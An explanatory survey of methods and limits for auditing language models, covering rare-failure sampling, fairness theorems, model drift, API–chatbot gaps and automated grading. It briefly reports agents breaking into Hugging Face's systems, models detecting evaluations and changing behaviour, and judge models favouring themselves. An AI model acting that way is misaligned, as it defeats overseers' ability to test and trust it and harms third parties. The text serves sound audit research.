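Measuring a very rare failure takes more cases than ruling out a common one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about ten million runs. A direct count in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found eight failures in 100,000 runs, so the true rate could still plausibly be from about 3 to 16 in 100,000.

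A large company could probably produce 36 million responses, since OpenAI's researchers sorted 11.4 million prompts for their study. Grading them is harder, because at one minute each it would take people 600,000 hours, or about 300 years of full-time work, so testers are turning to automated grading. The auditor also needs 3,000 realistic requests from each group for each task, including groups with few members. The number of combinations therefore makes a complete audit of any fixed list of groups and tasks extremely expensive, but not impossible.

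### Whose failures count

A general-purpose model has no single failure rate independent of the requests it gets, so an auditor has to choose a mix of requests before calculating one. Suppose one chatbot fails on 1% of emails and 10% of legal questions, while another fails on 4% of both. In an office where 90% of requests are emails and the rest are legal questions, the first chatbot fails 1.9% of the time and is better than the second. At an advice centre where those proportions are reversed, it fails 9.1% of the time and is worse.

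An auditor could simply choose the weights, for example by counting every group and task equally, and get a definite number. But another auditor could choose different weights for equally good reasons and rank the two chatbots in the opposite order. Testing more cases wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it would only make each auditor's number more precise.

Anthis and colleagues compare language models with tools that predict reoffending. Developers usually build such a tool for one jurisdiction, so a tester knows whose results to compare. Anthis and colleagues say it is unclear what the target population would be for a language model, partly because the training text is not a database of people with recorded characteristics.

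That reason is weak, because a test's target population depends on how people use the model, not on its training data. If a court used a language model to predict reoffending, a tester could check the predictions against the records of that court's defendants, as ProPublica did with COMPAS in Florida. But nobody has a complete list of a model's uses, so the tester can't add them up to get a population for the model as a whole. That is a strong objection to a general verdict on the model, but it doesn't count against an audit of one use.

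### Whether one model could be fair everywhere

Anthis and colleagues also cite *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021). Other researchers had proposed that a regulator or data curator convert data about people into a cleaned-up form, called a representation, so that any classifier trained on it would be fair, whatever its purpose. Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation can guarantee this.

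Their simplest result concerns demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups. In any population with two groups, a yes-or-no rule that doesn't give everyone the same answer will always accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. If the applicants are all people like these two, the rule accepts everyone from one group and nobody from the other, which is the largest possible gap.

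Suppose a bank approves loans for everyone who earns more than $40,000. If half of each group across the country earns that much, the two groups' national approval rates are equal. But at a branch where the applicants from group A are mostly lawyers and those from group B are mostly students, the same rule will approve far more of group A. Lechner and colleagues illustrate this with a data set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, and a local branch with 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. Fairness at the branch depends on those 117 applicants, whom the designer of the representation has never seen.

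A similar result holds for equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. If a classifier makes some mistakes, a critic can generally construct a population in which it is wrong about everyone in one group and right about everyone in the other. Lechner and colleagues measure unfairness by averaging the gaps between groups in false negative and false positive rates. They prove that if a classifier is sometimes right, sometimes wrong, and doesn't give everyone the same answer, there is a population on which this measure is at least half its maximum.

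These proofs assume yes-or-no decisions and allow any population. They apply as much to a minimum height for a fairground ride as to a language model, since a critic can always imagine a queue of tall adults from one group and small children from another. The hospital software described earlier would also be unfair on some imaginable set of patients, but auditors can still test it on the hospital's real ones. Lechner and colleagues agree that demographic parity is achievable when the designer knows the population. *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* (2023) also interprets the result as ruling out a guarantee for every possible task, but not fairness in a particular one.

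Their main theorem is closer to the case of a general-purpose model because it concerns two tasks with the same people. Suppose a representation contains enough information to predict perfectly both who will repay a loan and who has a certain illness. Someone could then misuse the illness prediction to decide who gets a loan, or the repayment prediction to decide who gets treatment. The theorem implies that at least one of these uses will violate equalized odds, unless repayment and illness are each equally common in the two groups. So no representation can allow accurate decisions on both tasks and also guarantee that every use of it is fair.

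The guarantee in this theorem has to hold even against a person who is trying to discriminate. The theorem doesn't rule out one model being fair on many tasks. For example, a model that predicted both outcomes perfectly and used each prediction only for its own task would satisfy equalized odds on both. The theorem is a better argument against a provider making promises on behalf of other companies, since the provider can't guarantee that everything they build on its model will be fair.

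Anthis and colleagues also give a more practical reason to think that no model can be fair everywhere. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, while a doctor may need it to consider sex or pregnancy, so removing this information for the lender makes the model worse for the doctor. This would be decisive if a model had to treat gender the same way in every use, but people can tell a language model what the task is. Anthis and colleagues allow that models may eventually follow a general instruction to apply whatever kind of fairness suits the context. Current methods may not do this reliably, but neither Lechner's theorem nor the practical argument shows that it is impossible.

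### Sampling instead of testing everything

Auditors of company accounts check only a sample of invoices, just as pollsters interview only a sample of voters. A random sample of 3,000 conversations without a failure would rule out an overall failure rate above 1 in 1,000, however many kinds of people the model served. On this view, an audit doesn't need to test all 36 million cases.

But the sample gives an average, which can hide failures concentrated in a few cells. If 3,000 cases fall at random among 11,880 equally common cells, about 78% of the cells will get no cases. A model could fail every time in 11 of the cells, never fail in the others, and still have an overall failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

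A better plan is to sample cells instead of conversations. The auditor picks 300 of the 11,880 cells at random and tests each with 3,000 cases, which takes 900,000 cases instead of the 36 million needed to test every cell. If there are no failures in any of the 300, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of cells have a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. This result describes groups and tasks rather than the average conversation.

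This plan answers much of the objection about numbers, though about 120 cells could still be bad without the auditor knowing which. It also needs a complete list of cells to draw from, like the register that lets pollsters draw a random sample of voters, and no such list exists for what people do with a chatbot.

### Using real conversations

The closest equivalent to a register is the provider's record of conversations. If auditors take last month's conversations as the target population, they have a denominator for the failure rate and don't have to invent the weights. Anthis and colleagues themselves want companies to share information about how people use their models and how the models respond to real prompts.

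Small groups are the main difficulty. Suppose a group produces 1 in 100,000 conversations. On a service with a billion equally active users, that would be 10,000 people. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about ten of theirs. If none of the ten contained a failure, the auditor could rule out only failure rates above 26%, and the ten would probably be about several different tasks. The auditor would need a sample of 300 million to collect 3,000 conversations from this group. Selecting the group's conversations directly would take far less work, but the records rarely show who belongs to it.

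Records of use also leave out people who have stopped using the service. Suppose a chatbot fails 30% of the time for a group that makes up 2% of its users and 5% of the time for everyone else, an overall rate of 5.5%. If half the group stops using it, the overall rate falls to about 5.3%, although nobody is getting better answers. The people in the right-hand half of Mitchell's chart may be missing from the records from the start. When a landlord asks a chatbot which applicant to choose, the records include the landlord's request, but the rejected applicant may never have used the chatbot.

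The population also changes as people find new uses for the model, so a sample from November describes only that month's use. Lechner and colleagues' loan example shows why a rule that treats two groups equally in one population may not do so in the next. Real conversations can therefore support a claim about the people who used a service during a certain period, which is much more than a benchmark of convenient tasks can do, but not a claim about everyone the model will serve.

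### Whether better models make coverage unnecessary

The groups an audit missed would matter less if models hardly ever failed. The best models now do very well on average, but a high average can hide repeated failures on the same kind of request.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured this with *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one question and three close variants that change details such as names or layout. The researchers collected six responses to every question from each of 18 models and calculated two scores. The first is the chance of a correct answer on a single try. The second is the chance that a model is right every time when it answers each of a family's four questions four times. Occasional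 mistakes reduce the second score sharply. If a model answers a question correctly in five of its six responses, there is only a one-in-three chance that four responses drawn from those six are all correct.

These are the results for six of the models. The last two columns divide the 16-try score by type of question:

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16, maths and rule-following | All 16, vision |
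|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on all 16 tries. Better models fail less on both measures, but two models with similar single-try averages can differ a lot in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

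GPT-6.2 Astra, the leader, answered correctly 97.8% of the time on one try, and its chance of at least one correct answer in four tries was only 97.9%. So it got about 2% of the questions wrong nearly every time, a pattern that matters for audits. A user with one of those questions can't get a good answer by asking again.

Mistakes in perceiving images made up 73% of wrong answers. Someone who asks a chatbot only for text may rarely encounter this weakness, while a blind person who relies on it to describe photographs could encounter it every day. The benchmark doesn't test this directly, since it has no breakdown by group. Its failure rates are also higher than people would see in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. Human raters also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one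 try, and nobody tested them on the variants.

As failures become rarer, an audit also needs more cases to find enough of them to look for a pattern. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, it needs a thousand times as many cases as at one in 100. The relative gap between groups can grow even while everyone's results improve. If the failure rate falls from 5% to 0.5% for most users and from 10% to 5% for one group, that group's rate goes from twice the others' to ten times. Better models reduce the harm that an incomplete audit can miss, but the remaining harm may still fall more heavily on some groups.

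### Whether similar cases share their errors

The most promising reply to the argument is that the cells aren't independent. If a model handles medical questions from women in their forties well, it will probably do so for women in their fifties too. Auditors could then test some cells and estimate the rest, as structured regression does when it uses information from other groups.

Kim and colleagues found that failures can be highly concentrated. They turned school maths problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, creating about 100,000 versions of each problem, and tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. For the other two models, a single value accounted for 86% and 81% of the failures on certain problems.

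They used this concentration to save effort:

1. Test a sample of versions chosen at random.
2. Note which names and numbers appear in the failures, and choose those more often in the next sample.
3. Repeat until the samples contain many failures.
4. Estimate the overall failure rate, giving less weight to versions that the method chose too often.

In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for an equally precise estimate. In other cases the reduction was much smaller, for example a factor of 3.7. If the largest reduction applied to the 36 million cases, about 230,000 would be enough. But the method needs a complete description of the possible inputs and a right answer for each, and a general-purpose chatbot has neither. The method also estimates one overall rate, not a rate for every group.

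The juggling problem also shows that it is risky to assume similar cases have similar results. A tester who tried several fractions but not 2/7 would have missed most of the failures. Kelly and colleagues found something similar among the 12 best models. When a model failed at least once on a family of four questions, it had failed on only one of them 61% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the chance of getting a whole family right on all 16 tries was 80.5%, compared with 77.4% if failures on the four questions had been unrelated.

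Yet different models often failed on the same variant. On a spatial puzzle with four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one, although reviewers had checked that the underlying task was the same in all four. Something people couldn't see made that version hard for models. The way Kelly and colleagues selected their questions may have affected these patterns, and the variants differ in wording and layout, not in who is asking. Still, the results suggest that intuition is an unreliable way to decide which cases are alike.

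Evidence on whether results carry over from one group of people to another is mixed. Borrowing information across groups worked well for predicting hospital readmissions, but it would have badly underestimated Face++'s error rate for darker-skinned women. The answer depends on the model and the task, and an auditor can check it. Suppose the auditor has tested 300 cells thoroughly. They can set aside 50, predict those results from the other 250, and compare the predictions with the real figures. If the predictions are close and the auditor chose the 300 at random, it is reasonable to trust similar predictions for untested cells on the same list. The check doesn't cover groups and uses missing from the list.

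## When the model tested is not the model people use

An audit covers one model, accessed in one way, on one date. Even if the auditor measures every gap between groups correctly, the results may be a poor guide to what people actually use. They may be using a later version, or a chatbot with components the auditor never tested. A provider could also, in principle, give an auditor different answers from the ones it gives customers.

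### The same audit a year later

New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring software make sense only if the software stays much the same between audits. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether language models are that stable. The test imitated a venture capital fund that uses a model to choose investments. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The main comparisons used one pitch, for a language-learning tool, and varied only the founder's name and university. Each name suggested one of two genders and one of six origins, such as French, Kurdish or Han Chinese. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

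With three names for each combination of gender and origin, this gave 2 × 6 × 3 × 6 = 216 profiles. A model judged each profile 25 times, so one run took 5,400 calls. Facchini ran four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. In October 2026, six models judged the original pitch again and five new pitches. The three rounds total 248,400 calls.

The clearest effect was a premium for elite universities. Facchini reports it as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual amounts vary. These are the results for the original pitch:

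| Model | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | shut down | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 0.41 | replaced |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.24 | withdrawn | – |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | – | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 0.23 | retired | – |
| Mistral Large 2512 | – | 0.51 | 0.57 |
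| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Of the four models audited in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available a year later. Google and Mistral had shut theirs down, and the company that hosted DeepSeek-V3.1 had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

GPT-4.1's premium fell from roughly €17,000 per founder to €13,000, and its preference for French over white American names disappeared. The evidence for these changes is weaker than 5,400 calls per run might suggest, because calls about the same founder name aren't independent. If we treat the 36 names as the sample instead of the calls, none of the nine effects Facchini tracked changed significantly on its own. A joint test of all nine did find a change (p = 0.005). So GPT-4.1's preferences probably did change, but we can't be sure which ones.

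The direction of the premium was much more stable than its size. All 16 runs in the table favoured founders from elite universities, and so did 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch tested in October, after correction for multiple tests. A finding that these models favour such founders would therefore have stayed true, but a pass or fail based on the size of the premium might have changed. If a regulator had set a limit of 0.40, GPT-4.1 would have failed in 2025 and passed in 2026, under the same name and with identical prompts.

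A replacement model can also show the same bias in a different part of the decision. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often, but the difference in amounts among funded founders was only about €9,000. If unfunded founders are counted as receiving nothing, the gap grew from €31,000 to €75,000. An auditor who looked only at the amounts funded founders received would conclude that the bias had shrunk by more than two-thirds.

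Facchini doesn't claim that the premium is unfair, since education is not a protected attribute and investors may have reasons to value it. The premium served as a test case because it was large and appeared in all the models.

### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audited model can change. In **version drift**, the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) stay the same, but the provider changes how it runs, for example by altering a safety filter, a default setting or the computers behind it. Anthropic did this in July 2026 when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new filter. In **product drift**, the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in a changelog, so an auditor who looked only at the model's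 responses would not see the announcement.

Facchini can't tell which kind of drift affected GPT-4.1, because both would look the same from outside. The 2025 responses include no record of which model produced them, so the comparison relies on the calling code to identify the model.

The study has other limits. Three of the four comparisons between an old model and its successor span a year, which mixes the effect of the new model with the effect of time. Facchini also repeated each 2026 run only once, so the study can't show how much results normally vary. That variation may be large. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell by half in five weeks, but it had also differed between the first and second halves of a single run (0.27 and 0.42). GPT-4.1 looks steadier because its premium barely moved in the same five weeks. Facchini also worked out the theory of drift after seeing the first two rounds of data,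 and the study covers only one task.

Auditors get little warning of changes. OpenAI and Mistral both promise six months' notice before they withdraw a generally available model, but each gave three months for its model in this study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in this case. Anthropic promises 60 days, and Google states no minimum for its stable models. The companies can edit the documentation that contains these promises, and none of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

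Customers can protect themselves a little by requesting a dated version instead of a general name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports, for example, that DeepSeek has used the general name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024. But Facchini had requested a dated version of GPT-4.1, and the results still changed.

Abraham and Bucknall also checked whether outsiders can match a provider's published safety tests to the model it serves. Seven of the nine providers they studied publish test results with numbers. None publishes enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model customers use is the one in the safety report. Readers therefore can't be certain that the system cards discussed earlier describe the models in use.

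### The programming interface and the chatbot

Auditors usually test a language model through its application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to the model and collect the responses. This is the right choice if a deployer's own software uses the API, as the imaginary investment fund's would. But most people use a chatbot, where the provider adds hidden instructions, web search, filters, and sometimes a memory of the user.

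Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared the two for GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in. They took 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety. They asked each question three times through ChatGPT and three times through the API, with web search off and then on, and collected 4,812 responses. These are the shares of correct answers:

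| Test | API, no search | ChatGPT, no search | API, search | ChatGPT, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

ChatGPT did slightly worse than the API in three of the four comparisons, but better on SafetyBench with search on. The differences were statistically significant only on SafetyBench, where they went in opposite directions.

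Answers would vary somewhat even on the same route, because the model doesn't always give the same answer twice. On BBQ without search, two API responses to the same question disagreed 8.9% of the time, and two ChatGPT responses disagreed 10.0% of the time. An API response and a ChatGPT response disagreed 13.0% of the time. So most of the disagreement between the API and ChatGPT was ordinary randomness, but the change of route added to it. The sources differed far more than the answers. With search on, the API and ChatGPT shared only 4% of the web pages they cited for the same question.

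*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison, covering seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine tests. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chatbot interfaces, but the gap varied a lot. On BBQ, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%).

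GPT-5.3 Instant did better on BBQ in ChatGPT than through the API, the opposite of what Encarnación and colleagues found for the same model and test. The two teams used different questions and kinds of account, and each used only about 200 questions, so chance may also have contributed to the discrepancy. Whatever the cause, an auditor can't convert an API result into a chatbot result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

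An auditor might instead try to recreate the chatbot through the API. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding hidden instructions that had circulated publicly. The API's answers became about as variable as the chatbot's, but the average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. Changing the available settings for randomness and reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either. Providers don't reveal exactly which model the chatbot uses, so part of the gap may come from comparing two different models.

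Multiple-choice tests may also understate the difference. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond in longer conversations that could reinforce a user's delusions. GPT-4o generally behaved better in ChatGPT than through the API, and advised users to seek help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT, though the differences were much smaller. Both models are now old, but the reversal is another reason not to assume that a chatbot is always safer or always less safe than its API.

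The two multiple-choice studies didn't compare how well the models serve different groups of users, so how a chatbot's extra components affect a gap between groups is unknown. Suppose a model used through the API fails for 5% of one group and 10% of another group of equal size, and the chatbot's extra components add three points to the overall failure rate. If the extra failures are spread evenly, the rates become 8% and 13%, and the gap stays at five points. If they all fall on the second group, the rates become 5% and 16%, and the gap grows to 11 points. The name-swap tests described earlier are especially vulnerable to this problem, since a name may affect a chatbot partly through its memory feature.

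### A provider that could answer auditors differently

In the cases so far, the auditor tested the wrong model or used the wrong route by accident. An auditor certifying a model must also consider a harder case, where the provider wants to look fairer than it is. The auditor then has to use the answers to their own questions to get some assurance about the answers other people will get.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) shows that how hard a model is to audit under manipulation depends on its capacity, meaning its ability to fit any pattern of answers, even a random one. A rule that approves everyone above a certain income has low capacity, so an auditor can learn nearly everything about it from a few answers. A model that stores a separate answer for every possible applicant has the highest capacity, and the auditor can't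 use its answer about one applicant to predict its answer about another.

Their theorem is that if a model can fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions gives a stronger guarantee than random sampling. It applies to yes-or-no decisions about two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 possible applicants and the auditor asks about 100 from each. The other 900 answers in each group could be anything. The difference between the two acceptance rates can lie anywhere from −1 to +1, a range of 2, and the auditor's questions narrow that range only to 1.8. In general,

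remaining range = 2 − (share of group A checked + share of group B checked)

The formula depends only on how many people the auditor checks in each group, so choosing those people cleverly doesn't help. To guarantee a narrow range, the auditor would have to check nearly everyone.

When the provider gives everyone the same model, a random sample of a few hundred people can still estimate the gap with an ordinary margin of error. The theorem is about what an auditor can guarantee without trusting the provider, and the paper offers no evidence that any company has abused that trust.

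Godinot and colleagues then measured the remaining uncertainty for four common types of model, from simple linear rules to large combinations of decision trees. They used data on students' exam results, reoffending and incomes, and assumed that the auditor could check a tenth of the people. Across about 500 settings, the uncertainty increased with capacity on all three datasets. The versions that predicted new cases best were mostly easy to audit, because they had fairly low capacity. The results were more mixed on the smallest dataset, which had 395 students.

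That is good news about honest providers, but the wish for an accurate model gives auditors little protection, because in most cases the hardest version to audit was within one percentage point of the best one's accuracy. The experiments didn't include language models, which have far more capacity than a small decision tree and are probably closer to the theorem's worst case. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the ability to ask questions.

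### What wider access would and would not fix

Brundage and colleagues divide auditors' access to a model into levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internal workings, and white-box access adds all of it, including the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, logs and company documents. In practice, the developer decides how much access outsiders get.

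One argument for giving auditors more access is that questions alone can't efficiently cover the enormous range of possible inputs (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). But Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) show in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the value of access depends on what the auditor wants to know. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each network's access, number of questions and computing power.

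One task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions for 1,650 simple classifiers whose gaps were known. With enough computing power, asking up to 100 questions instead of a handful reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Seeing inside the classifier reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the outputs, which any auditor can see. For an ordinary breakdown of errors by group, an auditor should therefore usually ask for more test cases before the weights.

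Another task was to decide whether a reported answer belonged to the question asked. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many questions it asked. Full access raised its chance of rating an altered answer as more suspicious than an honest one from 50% to about 69% on average, so it still often failed. Both tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the numbers may be very different for a chatbot.

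The researchers did use language models in a third task, detecting lies. With full access and the most data, their detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged 0.67 on other kinds, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Access may also help less if a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Goyal and colleagues cite 2025 research that found language models can often detect evaluations.

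Even with full access to a model in November, an auditor can't tell which model will answer customers in March. Facchini proposes that every response state the exact model version that produced it, and that a change of model trigger a new audit. If providers reported versions honestly, this would expose most product drift, but not every change in how a model runs. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose between September and October although the version label in its responses stayed the same.

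White-box access to the model also doesn't cover what the provider adds to the chatbot. To find out why ChatGPT and the API give different answers, an auditor would need the hidden instructions, the rules for choosing between models, and the search and filter settings. Wang and colleagues say that neither route currently lets outsiders see them.

What an outside audit can establish also depends on the terms of access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers from the evaluator METR carried out the only outside investigation. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal and colleagues. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

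Auditors can test the public product from ordinary accounts, without special access, and repeat the test without warning. The results describe what customers receive, and the provider has less opportunity to treat the auditor differently. But Wang and colleagues warn that companies' terms may forbid automated use of their chatbots. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of nine providers restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage outside testing.

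## Using AI to generate and grade the tests

Grading the 36 million test cases counted earlier would take people about 300 years at one minute each. Language models can write and grade tests much faster. Anthis and colleagues see this as a promising response to their own argument, because people could not realistically test so many uses themselves. They also warn of "bias all the way down", since the models that write and grade the tests may share the faults of the model under test.

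### From a written standard to a rate

ASSERT is a tool from Microsoft that automates most of an audit. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, demonstrate it by measuring how often GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, misleads people in conversation. The audit has six steps:

1. The researchers describe the behaviour and the setting in plain language. A language model drafts a list of specific patterns, such as inventing a source, and the researchers edit the list.
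2. The tool turns the list into a rubric that states what evidence a judge needs for each mark. This one has ten criteria: six things GPT-5.5 must not do, and four it must do when the situation calls for them, such as admitting uncertainty.
3. Another model, Grok-4.3, writes the test cases. The researchers crossed the six forbidden behaviours with four situations, such as a user who states something false, and asked for five scenarios per combination, which makes 6 × 4 × 5 = 120.
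4. Grok-4.3 also plays the user and talks to GPT-5.5 for six turns.
5. A judge model, here GPT-5.5 itself, reads each transcript, sets aside criteria that don't apply and marks the others. One failed criterion fails the whole transcript.
6. The tool reports the share of transcripts that passed.

GPT-5.5 passed 82% of the time, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 87%. An auditor could compare groups the same way by making the type of user one of the dimensions in step 3.

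The 82% estimates how often GPT-5.5 would pass in the conversations this setup produces, where Grok-4.3 writes the test cases and plays the user, the 24 combinations are weighted equally, and GPT-5.5 is the judge. It doesn't estimate the share of real ChatGPT conversations that are free of deception. Fogliato and colleagues say that a claim about real use needs a separate argument connecting the test cases to that use.

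Collecting more transcripts doesn't provide that argument. Suppose GPT-5.5 would pass 82% of the time in situations that Grok-4.3 tends to write and 60% of the time in situations Grok-4.3 never writes, which make up a fifth of real use. The pass rate in real use is then 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 60% = 77.6%. The interval from 120 transcripts happens to include that figure. With 12,000 transcripts, the interval would shrink to about 81% to 83% and exclude it, because the extra transcripts would all come from the same kinds of situation. Even that interval might be too narrow, since scenarios from one template resemble each other and carry less information than independent ones.

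### One model, many scores

Fogliato and colleagues changed one part of the audit at a time to see how much the score moved. Regrading the same transcripts five more times gave scores of 81% to 83%, and rerunning the conversations gave 82% to 87%, so they treat differences that small as noise. Other changes had larger effects. The score rose above 90% when GPT-5.5 replaced Grok-4.3 as the simulated user. This could mean that the GPT-5.5 being audited behaved better, or that the new user gave it fewer chances to go wrong.

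The choice of judge mattered most. The researchers had three models talk to the same simulated user, then had all three grade every transcript:

| Judge | Score for GPT-5.5 | Score for Opus 4.7 | Score for Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok-4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

One judge ranked GPT-5.5 first and another ranked it last. Two of the three judges ranked their own model first, which suggests favouritism. But the third, Grok-4.3, did not, and it passed nearly everything it graded.

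Judges can also give similar total scores while disagreeing about individual cases. As judges, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave GPT-5.5 almost the same score, but of the 120 transcripts, at least one of them marked 36 as failures and both marked only 10. The judges also disagreed about what kind of error was most common. All three models seemed weakest at avoiding false statements when GPT-5.5 was the judge, but at resisting pressure from the user when Grok-4.3 was. A developer who used these results to decide what to fix would be guided more by the choice of judge than by the model's behavior.

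A longer rubric also lowers scores. If a transcript must meet all ten criteria to pass, and a judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly marking a failure on each, only 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of a flawless model's transcripts will pass.

The researchers also audited how models represent disability, respond to people in crisis and infer sensitive attributes. Scores for inferring sensitive attributes varied by no more than about 6 points, but the crisis response score for the hardest kind of prompt differed by more than 30 points from the score for a natural mixture. Fogliato and colleagues advise against treating a difference between systems as decisive if reasonable changes to the audit could produce one as large. The same caution should apply to gaps between groups.

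### Betting against the model

Automated testing also lets an auditor choose what to test next as results come in, but ordinary statistical tests can be unreliable when used this way. An auditor who recalculates a p-value after every case and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will eventually "find" a problem even in a model that has none.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot answers at least 90% of requests correctly for every group that makes up at least 5% of users. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim. For each case, the auditor picks a group, draws a random request from it, has the answer graded, and multiplies the money by

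probability of this result if accuracy is 70% / probability of this result if accuracy is 90%

The 70% is the auditor's guess about a badly served group. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78. A short run might look like this:

| Case | Group chosen | Answer | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 75 | Right | $0.78 |
| 2 | Over 75 | Right | $0.60 |
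| 3 | Dialect speakers | Wrong | $1.81 |
| 4 | Dialect speakers | Right | $1.41 |
| 5 | Dialect speakers | Wrong | $4.23 |
| 6 | Dialect speakers | Wrong | $12.70 |
| 7 | Dialect speakers | Right | $9.88 |
| 8 | Dialect speakers | Wrong | $29.64 |

The auditor can reject the claim once the money reaches $20, which is 1 / 0.05. If accuracy is exactly 90%, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1. If accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average. No way of choosing groups or deciding when to stop can make such a game profitable on average. If the auditor could reach $20 more than one time in 20, they would end with more than the $1 stake on average. The risk of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, whenever the auditor stops.

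If a group's true accuracy is 70%, this bet typically succeeds after about 20 cases. Showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000 requires far more, 3,000 cases, because ruling out a rare failure is much harder than finding a common one.

Passing a model is harder. The auditor sets a budget in advance, for example 40 cases. After using it up, the auditor starts a second bet, this time against the claim that the groups being chosen are badly served. If that bet reaches $20, the model passes. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully pass a model before the budget runs out, because an auditor who learns from results might still find a failing group. A pass means only that this auditor's strategy did not find a failing group. It supports a claim about every group only if the strategy would eventually find any failing group that exists.

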